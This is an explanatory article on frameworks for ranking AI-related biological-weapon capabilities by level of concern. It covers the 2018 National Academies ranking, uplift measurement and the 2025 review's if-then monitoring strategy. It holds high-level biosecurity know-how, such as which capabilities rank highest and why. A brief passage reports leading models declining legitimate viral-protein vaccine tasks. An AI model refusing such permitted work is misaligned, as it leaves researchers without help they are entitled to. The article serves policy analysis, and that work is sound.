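# Classifying the biological-weapon-relevant capabilities of AI models by level of concern

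## What does it mean to rank a capability by level of concern?

Some AI systems explain laboratory methods, and others predict the shape of a protein or propose a new one. Most of this work serves medicine and basic research, but a few of the same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon. Expert bodies, research institutes and AI companies therefore sort the abilities into levels of concern to decide what to test more closely and what to restrict. A level of concern is an expert judgment of how much one possible misuse should worry defenders, relative to others. It is not a probability that anyone will attempt the misuse or succeed at it.

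### Concern, threat and risk

The vocabulary comes from *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, a 2018 report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Synthetic biology is the engineering of living things with designed genetic parts. In the mid-2010s, American officials and scholars disagreed about how much the field had changed the danger of biological weapons. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, discussed genome editing in the section on weapons of mass destruction in his 2016 threat assessment to Congress. Sceptics answered that an attacker might find a natural pathogen easier to use and just as effective. The Department of Defense asked the National Academies to work out how much concern the various advances deserved.

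The committee gave several everyday words fixed meanings. A capability is an actor's ability to produce and use a harmful biological agent, and an actor is any person or group that might attempt an attack. A threat is a capability combined with the intent to cause harm. A vulnerability is a malicious capability that a country is not currently well protected against. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm. Concern is the committee's opinion about what a capability means for defence, and the level of concern is the relative strength of that opinion.

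These definitions explain why the committee did not present its ranking as an estimate of risk. Suppose two capabilities are equally worrying on scientific grounds, while a hostile government is pursuing the first and nobody has shown any interest in the second. The level of concern is the same for both, but their risks may differ greatly. Estimating those risks requires knowing who is pursuing each capability, what they want and what they can already do, and much of that information is secret. The committee used only unclassified sources, so it could not fully estimate the likelihood of harm. It also lacked classified information on American defences, which is why it wrote of "potential vulnerabilities". Relying on unclassified sources allowed it to publish its reasoning for outsiders to check, and officials with access to intelligence could add the missing information themselves.

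The levels of concern are relative. The experts worried more about an item at the top of the list than about the other items, but the ranking cannot be used to compare it with an unrelated danger such as a natural pandemic. The committee also did not consider benefits. A high level of concern is a reason to examine a capability more closely, but justifying a restriction requires a separate argument about what would be lost.

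In later writing about AI, a "capability of concern" usually means something an AI system, rather than a person, can do in biology that could contribute to serious harm if misused. This is only part of a capability in the 2018 sense, because a person would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) assessed what AI tools can do and recommended combining the result with the 2018 framework for a full assessment of risk. It also warned that reviewers who confuse capability with intent may hinder legitimate research.

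### General-purpose models and biological AI tools

Two kinds of AI system appear in nearly every classification. A general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, handles many kinds of task and takes instructions in ordinary language. It is usually built on a large language model. A biological AI tool learns from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predicts or designs biological things. The terms "biological design tool", "biological AI model" and "biological tool" mean roughly the same thing.

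Jonas Sandbrink argued in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) that language models mainly lower barriers to misuse, while biological design tools mainly raise the ceiling of harm, meaning the worst outcome the most skilled actors could cause. Most later work has adopted this distinction. In Sandbrink's account, language models extend existing capabilities to more people by gathering scattered knowledge, explaining it to people without training and helping when an experiment goes wrong. Biological design tools raise the ceiling because they might make it possible to design agents more dangerous than those found in nature.

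Sandbrink illustrated this with curves that rank all the world's actors by how much harm they could cause. At present, most individuals could cause little or none, and a very few could cause large-scale harm. Language models raise the whole curve without much changing its highest point, while design tools raise the highest point. Together they do both, and allow more people to reach the new highest point. The curves are a sketch and aren't based on measurements. Sandbrink also noted that language models that carry out research on their own might eventually raise the highest point too.

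The tools favoured experts partly because they were hard to use. Stephanie Batalis, in *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer on the state of the field in autumn 2023, pointed out that a user had to choose a suitable tool, set it up, judge its predictions, and then make and test the result in a laboratory. Novices were unlikely to manage this. Batalis also cautioned that people can already find the basic scientific information without AI, and that trained scientists do not need a chatbot to explain their own field to them. AI may therefore lower a barrier that was not very high, or one that was not what stopped people.

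The two-part claim has since become close to a consensus among biosecurity specialists. The *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) developed with an international forum on AI and biology, makes both parts of the claim, and its signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the geneticist George Church. Sandbrink also signed, so the statement is more a sign of how widely the view is held than independent confirmation of it. However, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about the empirical question of whether harmful AI capabilities mostly help people who already have expertise or mostly enable those who have little.

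AI agents make the distinction harder to apply. An agent is a general-purpose model that can plan, remember earlier steps and operate other software. If it can also run a biological AI tool, its user may no longer need the skills that Batalis listed. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says such pairings could have both effects at once. An agent could let beginners use specialised tools, and it could help experts combine several tools to produce designs that would be difficult to reach with any one of them. Testing the model and the tool separately could miss both effects.

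Some evidence supports the first effect. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on seven leading models for the research institute RAND. Many scored around 80% on questions about which tool performs a given function. All of them did worse when the question described a realistic research scenario, and most could not run the tools with perfect consistency, often because they mishandled data. So the agents could take over the first steps of using a tool, which weakens the assumption that only specialists can start. The study did not establish that a beginner with an agent could complete a sophisticated design, and Lee and colleagues called for more targeted tests of that.

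General-purpose models have also begun to do design work themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reported that the company's models could design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets in a first round of laboratory tests. In that round, specialised models still supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test, and the success rate was below the 19% in the original paper on one specialised tool. Still, a general-purpose model had done part of the work that Sandbrink used to define the other class. The distinction between the classes still describes how developers build and train a system, but it has become a poorer guide to who can use the system and for what.

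### Uplift, dual use and the design cycle

The amount by which AI lowers a barrier is usually called uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other resources available. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes it as a reduction in the expertise, time or resources that a task demands. Researchers measure it by comparing a group that has an AI system with a group that has only baseline resources, often ordinary internet access. Suppose that 30 of 100 novices complete a harmless laboratory exercise with the internet alone, and 45 of 100 complete it when they also have a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points for that exercise, those people and that baseline. Trained biologists might gain nothing, because nearly all of them would have succeeded without the model. A model therefore has no single amount of uplift, and a classification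 that depends on uplift has to specify which group of users the uplift was measured for.

Nearly every capability in this field is dual use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. A better understanding of how a virus interacts with the immune system helps people design vaccines, and might help someone defeat them. The developer's purpose is therefore very little help in judging the level of concern. Reviewers have to ask what else the capability would allow, and how much more it would help than existing methods.

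They also have to ask which part of the work it affects. Biological engineering usually follows the design-build-test-learn cycle, which the National Academies used to organise their 2025 review. Researchers decide what they want and use computer models to propose candidates, turn a digital design into physical material, test whether it behaves as expected, and use the results to improve the next design. Software can greatly speed up designing and learning while leaving the laboratory work much as it was, and a digital design cannot infect anyone. An impressive result in computational biology therefore does not translate directly into a high level of concern.

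### Five things a scheme can classify

Some published schemes classify capabilities, while others classify individual tools, whole models, training data or the questions that people ask a model. The labels can look alike, but a "high" in one scheme cannot be converted into a "high" in another because the schemes classify different things. This choice matters a great deal for a tool that a university laboratory might train to propose vaccine candidates that should keep working as a virus evolves, which is among the legitimate uses of biological AI tools that Batalis described.

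A scheme that ranks capabilities, such as the 2018 ranking, would not assess this particular tool. The 2018 committee deliberately examined possible applications of synthetic biology rather than particular techniques or products. Later schemes of this kind would rate how worrying it would be if somebody misused the general ability to predict how a virus changes, whichever program supplied it. The laboratory's good intentions would not lower that rating, and the existence of ten similar tools would matter only as a sign that the ability was easy to obtain.

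Reviewers who classify tools would examine the laboratory's own software. The best-known classification of this kind is the Global Risk Index, which RAND produced with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. *BioTIER* (2026) summarises the index's criteria as capabilities, misuse potential, accessibility and technological maturity. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the index labels 13 of its 57 advanced tools "Red", for high concern, and 15 "Amber", for which a case-by-case assessment should follow. Classifying tools takes account of details that a ranking of capabilities would leave out. Two vaccine tools with the same purpose could fall into different classes if one worked much better than the other or was available for anyone to download.

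AI companies classify whole models. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which the company commits to act, and they test each new general-purpose model against them. OpenAI, for instance, designates a model "High capability" if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm. The university's vaccine tool would normally fall outside such a policy because it is not the company's product. The company would consider it only as something its own model might operate, and testers would then assess how much the two could do together.

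A fourth approach ranks a capability by the data it depends on. The National Academies proposed in 2025 that the US government watch for new datasets as early signs of new capabilities, since a model cannot learn relationships for which nobody has collected evidence. A reviewer taking this approach would focus on what the laboratory trained the vaccine tool on and pay little attention to what the tool is for. Records linking the genetic sequences of viruses to the severity of the disease they cause would raise more concern than a collection of ordinary protein structures. The main advantage of this approach is that reviewers can make the classification before the tool exists, since a dataset that worries them today may become the basis of a capability in a few years.

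The last approach, of which *BioTIER* is an example, sorts individual questions put to a general-purpose model and checks which ones the model refuses. A scientist at the vaccine laboratory might ask a model to explain how such tools work, then to help interpret a result, then to comment on a proposed change to a viral protein, and each request could fall into a different class. Mistakes in classifying these requests directly affect legitimate users. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the leading closed models frequently declined tasks involving viral proteins, which many vaccine designers work on every day. Interviews for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) also suggested that safeguards on models often restrict benevolent use.

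## How did the National Academies rank capabilities in 2018?

In June 2018 the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* sorted twelve capabilities that synthetic biology might give an attacker into five levels of concern. An expert committee made the ranking, which is older than ChatGPT and is not about AI, but later schemes that rely on expert judgement face many of the same difficulties.

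### The committee and its remit

The Department of Defense wanted to know which security concerns synthetic biology might raise, how soon they might arise, and what the options were for dealing with them. The National Academies' announcement, *If Misused, Synthetic Biology Could Expand the Possibility of Creating New Weapons* (2018), lists 13 committee members. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, chaired the group, and the others came from universities, a biotechnology company, a national laboratory, a state health department and similar institutions. Their backgrounds matter more than usual because the ranking reflects their judgment after long discussion.

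In the first phase, the National Academies drafted a framework, published it in a 2017 interim report and asked synthetic biologists, security specialists and policymakers for comments. In the second, they refined the framework and used it to assess the state of the field at the time.

The interim report had proposed assessing technologies, such as particular methods of editing genes, but by the final report the committee had switched to assessing capabilities. The National Academies made the change because a technology does no harm by itself and an attacker would usually need several together. A gene-editing method that helps to treat an inherited disease could also play a small part in many misuses, some worrying and some far-fetched, so a single rating for the method would not be very informative. In *NASEM Report*, an account of the launch briefing, Denton (2018) called this focus on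 capabilities perhaps the most influential aspect of the work, since much of the writing on biosecurity at the time dealt with dual-use technologies and research.

The committee used only unclassified material, so it could hold open meetings and webinars and take comments from a wide range of people. It kept its descriptions of misuse general so they would illustrate the problem without helping anyone cause it. Its remit covered only activities that could directly threaten human health or the ability of military personnel to do their jobs. This excluded attacks on crops, livestock, the environment or materials, although the committee thought such attacks would involve much the same technologies and that others might adapt the framework to cover them.

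### The four factors

The committee first reviewed earlier methods, including the approach in a 2004 National Academies report on dual-use research, often called the Fink report. It also considered "red-teaming", in which analysts imagine a particular attacker, weapon and target and work out what would happen. However, there are few real cases to check the scenarios against, and people can keep inventing new ones indefinitely. The committee chose instead to ask the same set of questions, grouped under four factors, about every capability.

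Usability of the technology covers how easy the relevant tools are to use, how fast they are developing, what barriers remain and whether other technologies make them more powerful. Concern rises as tools become easier to use, because more people can use them. Commercial demand also matters, since private investment can speed up a technology's development for reasons unrelated to weapons.

The committee assessed usability as a weapon separately, because a scientific achievement is not necessarily a weapon. It considered production and delivery, the number and severity of casualties, and how predictable the result would be. Attackers who cannot predict whether a method will work have to test it, which takes time and resources. An unpredictable method is therefore less concerning than a predictable one that would do the same damage.

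The committee assessed the requirements of actors by asking what expertise, resources and size of organisation an attack would need. This overlaps with the usability of the technology, but a technique that is routine in a specialist laboratory may still require a mix of skills that few groups could bring together.

The last factor, potential for mitigation, is whether defenders can deter or prevent an attack, recognise one when it happens, trace it to the people responsible and limit the damage. This factor means the level of concern can change while the biology stays the same. For example, if a government stockpiles an effective vaccine against a pathogen, concern about an attack with that pathogen should fall.

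The ratings express level of concern, so a "low" for requirements of actors means that few people could meet the requirements. A "high" for potential for mitigation means that mitigation would be difficult for defenders.

### From separate analyses to a ranking

The committee first collected information on each capability under the four factors, then compared the capabilities with one another. Taking one factor at a time, members drew a line from low to high and placed the first capability on it. They placed the second by discussing whether it deserved more or less concern than the first, and continued until they had placed every capability. They then divided the line into five categories. As the discussions went on, they sharpened some definitions and adjusted earlier placements.

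Each capability appeared on the line as a bar, drawn wider where the members were less certain or where the capability covered more varied cases. "Re-creating known pathogens" started as a single capability, but the organisms it covered were so different that its bar was very wide on some factors. The committee therefore split it into viruses and bacteria and assessed them separately. Viruses finished in the highest of the five levels and bacteria in the fourth. A single category would probably have received a middling rating that was wrong for both. So the breadth of a category can affect its rating as much as the evidence does, and the framework has no rule for how broad a category should be.

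In the final step, the members considered all the capabilities together and agreed on an overall order without calculating it. They assigned no numbers to the categories, gave no factor more weight than another and did not try to ensure that "medium" meant the same thing for different factors. According to the committee, this made agreement easier and lost nothing of value, because all of the judgements were relative.

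Adding up scores also posed a technical problem, because the factors overlap and a simple total would count some facts twice. For example, if an attack would require a large laboratory with many staff, that lowers concern under "requirements of actors", because few groups have such a laboratory, and again under "potential for mitigation", because the authorities are more likely to notice one. The committee thought that a more complex formula that multiplied the factors might handle the overlap, and it left that option to future users.

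### Twelve capabilities in five levels

The table gives the final ranking. Within a level, the order carries little weight here.

| Relative level of concern | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Highest | Re-creating known pathogenic viruses; making existing bacteria more dangerous; making biochemicals via in situ synthesis |
| Moderate to high | Manufacturing chemicals or biochemicals by exploiting natural metabolic pathways; making existing viruses more dangerous |
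| Moderate | Altering the human microbiome, immune system or genome (three separate entries); manufacturing chemicals or biochemicals by creating novel metabolic pathways |
| Lower | Re-creating known pathogenic bacteria; creating new pathogens |
| Minimal | Modifying the human genome using human gene drives |

In situ synthesis here means using engineered microbes to make a harmful substance inside the body. A metabolic pathway is the series of chemical reactions by which a living cell makes something. The microbiome is the microbes that live on and in a person. A gene drive is a genetic element designed to pass from parent to child in a way that spreads it through a population over generations.

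The committee judged that the technologies and knowledge needed for capabilities at the highest level of concern were already available to a wide range of actors. The same was largely true of the next level, but the limits of biology and of people's skills were a greater obstacle there. The committee considered capabilities at the moderate level conceivable but more futuristic, and judged that those at the lower level faced major design and implementation problems.

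Five of the twelve capabilities involve pathogens, three involve producing chemicals or biochemicals, and four involve altering the human body. The pathogen capabilities fall into the highest, second and fourth levels of concern, so a reviewer learns almost nothing about how concerned to be from a statement that a new tool "could help with pathogens".

The ranking did not simply follow public controversy either. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, noted in its news story *New report spotlights top synthetic biology threats* that the list included gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new or enhanced abilities. Such experiments on viruses had caused a public dispute in 2012, but making existing viruses more dangerous still ranked one level below the top.

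### Why the committee placed them there

The ratings for the separate factors make it easier to see why the committee placed a capability at a given level. The four capabilities below come from the two levels that the committee discussed most directly in terms of availability and difficulty.

| Capability | Usability of the technology | Usability as a weapon | Requirements of actors | Potential for mitigation | Overall |
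|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-creating known pathogenic viruses | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium-low | Highest |
| Making biochemicals via in situ synthesis | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | High | Highest |
| Creating new pathogens | Low | Medium-high | Low | Medium-high | Lower |
| Re-creating known pathogenic bacteria | Low | Medium | Low | Medium-low | Lower |

Re-creating known viruses reached the highest level of concern mainly because of the usability of the technology. Defenders were relatively well placed because researchers have studied known pathogens for a long time and can say whether a vaccine or treatment exists. The committee evidently decided that this did not offset how accessible the technology had become. It was also fairly confident in this judgement because so much is known about these pathogens.

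The committee rated creating new pathogens as a lower concern, though many people would expect a wholly new disease to rank highest. It judged a new pathogen just as usable as a weapon as a re-created virus, and harder to mitigate. The overall ranking was lower because the committee gave low ratings for technology and actors: designing a pathogen from scratch was extremely difficult, and very few people could attempt it. "Lower concern" therefore reflects feasibility in 2018 and does not mean that the outcome would be mild. Better design software could overturn that judgement, which is one reason the 2025 review returned to it.

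Re-creating known bacteria was placed in the same level for somewhat different reasons. Both capabilities received low ratings for technology and actors, but the committee was less worried about re-creating bacteria for use as a weapon and thought defenders were better prepared for it. The overall level doesn't show these differences, which anyone deciding what to do about the two capabilities would need to know.

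In situ synthesis was placed in the highest level of concern for a different reason. Its only "high" rating was for potential for mitigation, and the National Academies attributed its placement to the novelty of this kind of attack, which defenders had not prepared for and against which their existing options might not work well. Denton reported that when someone at the launch asked the panel what had surprised them most, Patrick Boyle, a committee member from the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, named the level of concern about this capability.

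Novelty alone did not put a capability in the highest level. The committee also rated modifying the human immune system and modifying the human genome "high" for mitigation, but it placed both in the moderate level because too little was known about how anyone would do it. Mitigation did the most to put in situ synthesis in the highest level, but it was also the factor on which the committee had the least evidence. Gathering significant data on American defences was outside the study's scope, and the committee described its treatment of mitigation as illustrative. Officials with better information about those defences might reasonably move in situ synthesis in either direction.

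The committee gave human gene drives a single rating of "low" instead of four separate ratings. A gene drive spreads only when people have children, so a harmful change would take many generations to move through a human population. At the briefing, the panel added that it was mostly concerned with the present and the near future. The rating does not cover drives in plants, animals and insects, which were outside the committee's remit. Denton observed that these could also have significant effects on human health, and the committee noted that some might become a concern later.

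### Problems with ranking by committee

The factor ratings do not fully account for the order. Manufacturing chemicals or biochemicals by exploiting natural pathways was rated at least as high as re-creating known viruses on all four factors, but the committee placed it one level lower, which no set of positive weights could produce. The committee explained that the work required a fair amount of skill and faced biological constraints, but the ratings for technology and actors should already have included those considerations. The committee either counted them again in its final discussion or took something else into account.

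The National Academies wrote that the final order could not be calculated from the factors, because members might bring additional information to the overall judgement, which the factors were meant to inform, not replace. This choice is defensible, since a formula would have looked more objective while concealing the same judgements in its weights. However, readers can follow only part of the reasoning, and a second panel that agreed with every factor rating could still publish a different order. The committee relied on its range of expertise and on facilitated discussion to stop individual members from dominating. These precautions are sensible, but they do not show how far another group would have agreed.

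Later expert rankings are hard to use as a check on the 2018 ranking because they tend to address different questions. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds, to rank a set of hypothetical biological threats. The experts tended to be most concerned about naturally occurring pathogens, followed by accidental and then deliberate releases of natural pathogens. This does not contradict the 2018 ranking, which left out natural outbreaks and accidents, but it suggests that the items at the top of the 2018 list might look less alarming beside dangers outside the committee's remit.

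The levels put capabilities in order of concern but don't show how much more worrying one level is than the next. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* (DiEuliis, Imperiale and Berger, 2024), co-written by two committee members, including the chair, describes the capabilities from the top two levels together as "high on the list". The two members seem to have treated the boundary between those levels quite loosely, so a regulator should be wary of attaching different rules to each side of it.

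The ranking is also limited because it rates each of its twelve capabilities separately. The committee warned that two capabilities combined might do more damage than either alone, or that one might help an attacker overcome an obstacle in another, but the ranking does not reflect these interactions. This limitation matters more for AI, since a single general-purpose model may assist with several capabilities at once.

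At the launch, the panel said it had left benefits out of its assessment partly because it did not intend to curtail legitimate research. Two members later wanted such assessments to cover benefits as well. By 2024, DiEuliis and colleagues had argued that future evaluations should analyse risks and benefits together, and noted that few existing frameworks, if any, did so.

### Did natural pathogens make it all beside the point?

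The sceptics' more basic objection was that ranking the possibilities synthetic biology adds hardly matters if natural pathogens already serve an attacker just as well.

In *Synthetic biology and biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) disputed the common story that online genetic data and cheaper DNA synthesis were making biology accessible to ever more people. They argued that this story focused on access to materials and information and overlooked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing something and cannot easily write down. It also paid too little attention to the institutions in which scientists work. As a result, they wrote, public discussion tended to present speculation about the future as though it described the present. Kathleen Vogel had made a related criticism of American intelligence assessments in *Intelligent assessment* (2013), published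 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. She argued that officials relied on a story of biotechnological revolution that left out much of the social and economic context in which the science develops.

The committee accepted some of this. It included the expertise an attacker would need in its framework, and ranked several of the more speculative capabilities well down the list. It also advised the Department of Defense to continue its existing defence strategies because they were still relevant. But it rejected the conclusion that synthetic biology changed nothing. It thought the field had widened the range of possible weapons, increased the range of people who could try to make them, and shortened the time they would need. Committee member Gigi Gronvall said more bluntly that synthetic biology "does expand the risk", in a comment carried by the biodefence newsletter Pandora Report (2018).

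The committee did not say whether an attacker would prefer the new methods to the old ones. It said this depended on the attacker's intentions, resources and abilities, which it had not studied, and it ranked each capability without regard to the alternatives. That was reasonable given its remit, but the sceptics can still ask how much synthetic biology adds where it offers another way to obtain something that already exists in nature, such as a known virus. Their argument is weaker for in situ synthesis, which the committee ranked highly because it did not resemble the attacks that defenders expected.

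The biggest difference between the 2018 ranking and current tests of AI models is that the ranking does not measure uplift. Measuring uplift requires comparing what a user can do with and without a model, and the committee deliberately made no comparison of this kind. A model could give some help with a capability in the highest level and still provide very little uplift, because the user could have managed about as well without it. Evaluators can therefore use the ranking to decide which areas to examine first, but not to determine whether a particular model makes a difference there.

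### A snapshot that others could update

The National Academies called the assessment a snapshot in time. To help others keep it current, the committee listed barriers limiting the capabilities and scientific developments to watch for, and marked the developments that commercial research was likely to bring about. It did not try to predict when they would happen. In NPR's *Report For Defense Department Ranks Top Threats From 'Synthetic Biology'* (2018), a scientist from outside the committee also noted that the assessment reflected the technology of the day. He or she asked what the next CRISPR would be, referring to the gene-editing technique that had transformed the field within a few years.

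However, a relative ranking is awkward to update, because moving one capability may mean moving its neighbours too. If a new capability is far more worrying than anything on the list, the committee advised either lowering the existing entries or adding a "very high" category. Lowering the entries could move a capability from "high" to "medium" even though nothing about it had changed. Anyone comparing two editions of the ranking would have to check whether a rating fell because defences had improved or because a more worrying capability had been added.

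DiEuliis and colleagues applied the framework to newer science in 2024. They found that microbiome research had overcome several of the barriers identified in 2018, and that American regulators had approved two microbiome treatments. This could raise concern about the usability of the technology. But the effects of most such treatments were short-lived, so the barrier to using the technology as a weapon could remain. The framework was useful here because its factors let the reviewers identify which parts of the 2018 judgement were out of date. They did not produce a new overall ranking.

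The framework worked less well on materials that combine living and non-living parts, such as building materials made with microbes. The main worries about these materials were economic, such as the theft of trade secrets, which the four factors barely covered. DiEuliis and colleagues concluded that the framework was probably sufficient for new science that affected conventional biological agents, but of limited use beyond that. They also complained that existing assessments of AI did not always draw on experts in the algorithms or the biological data. By then, the White House had asked the National Academies, in a 2023 executive order, for a new study of how AI could increase biosecurity risks or help reduce them.

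## What did the 2025 National Academies review say AI changes?

The new study appeared in March 2025 as *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. Michael Imperiale, who had chaired the 2018 committee, led this one with Lynda Stuart, a former head of the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington. The Department of Defense again sponsored the work. According to the National Academies' news release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), the committee found that existing AI tools could design toxins, might help in narrow ways with modifying a pathogen, and could not design a completely new virus. Six months later, scientists reported working viruses with AI-designed genomes. Those viruses infect only bacteria, but the result is an early test of how well the committee's findings still hold.

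### What AI adds

The National Academies committee wrote its central question as ∆AI, the uplift that comes from AI tools in particular (delta is the mathematical symbol for change). It pointed out that many dangerous pathogens and toxins exist in nature and need no engineering, and that worries about people re-creating or altering them are older than AI. A tool therefore adds to concern only if it changes what people can do. This is a partial answer to the sceptics of 2018, who had asked how much synthetic biology added to what nature already offered.

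The ∆AI notation is less exact than it looks, because it has no units and expresses the committee's judgement. The committee based that judgement on published research and on what experts told it at three public meetings between August and October 2024. It ran no trials comparing people who had AI tools with people who did not. The findings describe the tools of late 2024.

The committee studied AI tools trained on biological data. It left out general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude, except to consider how they might later act as assistants for specialised tools. Its main task concerned biological agents that spread from person to person and could cause an epidemic or pandemic, but it chose to look at local threats as well. It used no classified information and did not attempt a threat assessment.

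Because the review left out general-purpose models, its findings support much narrower conclusions. In Sandbrink's terms, the committee examined whether AI raises the ceiling of harm, and largely set aside whether AI allows more people to get near it. The committee did not mean "AI cannot design a new virus" as a verdict on AI and biological weapons as a whole. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, has since judged that the most immediate risk of misuse comes from lower barriers, which it attributed partly to language models.

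Even for the tools it covered, the committee offered ∆AI as one part of an assessment, which others should complete using the four factors of the 2018 framework. A better design tool mainly affects one of these factors, the usability of the technology. If reviewers found that a new tool made it much easier to design a class of harmful molecules, they would still have to ask whether the molecules would work as a weapon, whether the people who might want them could produce them, and whether doctors could treat the victims. If the answers were reassuring, a large ∆AI might hardly change the overall level of concern.

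AI can also lower concern by helping defenders. In early 2020, six weeks passed between the release of the coronavirus's genetic sequence and the publication of its spike protein's structure, which vaccine designers needed. The National Academies committee thought that by 2024 AI tools could have accurately predicted the structure of a similar protein within hours.

### From toxins to viruses

The committee examined three harmful applications, chosen to range from biologically simple to complex. It found that AI tools were most capable in the application likely to cause the least harm.

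The review found that AI models could already design toxins and redesign known ones. The committee expected any harm from a toxin to stay local, because toxins cannot reproduce or spread between people. A local attack can still kill people, but the committee had mainly been asked about pandemics, which are larger in scale.

The tools were much weaker at modifying existing pathogens to make them more virulent, or more harmful to the people they infect. They might model very specific features linked to virulence, but they could not model the whole process. *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary on the review, explains that virulence and transmissibility depend on networks of interacting molecules, on the host and on evolution. It also notes that the data needed to predict such traits did not exist in sufficient quantity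 or quality.

No available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could be used to train such a tool. However, it considered designing a virus from scratch the gravest of the three possibilities, and said that any development that led to this capability would be the most significant way for AI to increase the threat of an epidemic or pandemic.

The 2018 committee had ranked "creating new pathogens" low for similar reasons. The 2025 committee did not assign levels to its three applications, and probably no single label would have suited the design of a virus. "Low" would have been accurate about the tools of the time, but it would have drawn officials' attention away from the development they most needed to watch.

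The National Academies committee stated its finding about viruses in two ways, and the difference has since become important. In its summary, the committee said without qualification that no available tool could design a virus from scratch. Its formal conclusion is narrower and concerns both designing and building biological agents that can replicate and spread "with epidemic or pandemic potential".

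### Why the committee expected AI to change design most

The committee found that ∆AI was largest in the parts of the design-build-test-learn cycle that involve generating ideas and designing candidates, and much smaller in building and testing them. It contrasted biological designs, which somebody still has to make, with misinformation and deepfakes, which can do harm as soon as a computer produces them.

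This is why the committee looked at companies that make DNA to order. Many of them check orders for dangerous sequences, and the committee called this an important checkpoint for customers who use these services. It did not consider the checkpoint complete, and asked for more research on screening, including screening that uses AI.

The gap between design and production is much smaller for a single protein than for something as complex as a virus. The committee mentioned this when discussing medicine, because a therapeutic antibody is a protein and defenders could move quickly from a good design to a usable treatment.

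The gap between design and laboratory work is not permanent, because more reliable designs would need less testing and automated laboratories could take over some of the remaining work. The committee said both developments would significantly change its assessment. Its finding that AI mainly affects design therefore depends partly on how good the designs are, so a reviewer cannot treat progress in design as irrelevant to laboratory barriers.

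### Why it watched the data

The committee proposed that officials treat new datasets as early signs of new capabilities, and cited AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, in support. AlphaFold learned from about 200,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment and placed in a public database. Such data take a lot of labour to gather, and most biological data other than genetic sequences and protein structures were scattered, inconsistent or scarce. Officials might therefore see a new collection taking shape well before anyone trained a powerful model on it.

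Interpreting what they saw would be harder. The committee acknowledged that nobody had a method for working out how much data a given capability requires. In *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* (2026), Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that it is unclear whether a model needs data about a particular virus to reproduce it or could extrapolate from a general collection of viral genomes. If general collections are enough, there may be no distinctive dataset to serve as a warning.

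NTI reported in spring 2026 that companies were increasingly using private datasets to improve their biological tools, and that this could make the tools' capabilities less visible to outsiders. An agency that monitored only public databases would miss this change. Experts interviewed for the previous scan, Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, disagreed about whether data were the main constraint. Some thought enough data already existed and progress depended on better algorithms, while others considered the existing data too messy and incomplete.

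These objections weaken the case for relying on data alone, but the committee also wanted agencies to track the capabilities of models. It wanted the government to build more high-quality biological datasets too, including for vaccines and disease surveillance, so a new dataset would hardly be evidence of wrongdoing.

### The "if-then" strategy

Based on this reasoning, the committee recommended an "if-then" strategy to the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated AI models. The strategy's general form is "if dataset 'x' is collected, then monitor for the emergence of capability 'y'". If that capability developed, the agencies would look for a particular output, "z". The committee gave four examples, two starting from data and two from AI models.

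| If this appears | The agencies should |
|---|---|
| Clear links between viral sequences and measures of virulence | Evaluate whether AI models can predict or design virulence |
| Reliable collections of viral sequences linked to data on how disease spreads | Look for new AI models of transmissibility |
| AI models that infer how pathogens cause disease and spread | Watch for attempts to make existing pathogens more harmful |
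| AI models that could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate | Assess the risk of bioweapon development |

Suppose a scientific consortium published a data collection of the kind in the second row. The agencies would begin looking for models trained on it, and might evaluate one in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. If the model predicted poorly, they would keep monitoring. If it predicted well, they would reassess the risk using the four factors from 2018 and then consider what to do. The committee wanted thresholds that "activate risk assessment and mitigation", so crossing one would require the agencies to act but let them choose how. None of the responses is a ban, and proposals to control access to the data themselves go further than these responses do.

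A vaccine researcher described to the committee a case that illustrates a drawback of restricting first. The developers of AlphaFold 3 had planned to stop people from using its online service to design certain viral sequences. As a result, expert researchers who wanted to design a vaccine against mpox couldn't use the service at first and got access only after several weeks. An automatic ban might have shut them out altogether.

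*The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), from the same University of Virginia series, praises the strategy for tying decisions to things that officials can observe instead of speculation about future tools. That is an advantage, but the committee left the hardest part to the agencies. Its wording, such as "clear", "reliable" and "predictably", leaves open when a response should begin. It recommended that the agencies develop benchmarks and thresholds but proposed no values for them. The experts NTI consulted in 2026 described the same problem across the field. Evaluators had produced many measurements before anyone had decided how much risk was tolerable, which made it hard to turn results into policy.

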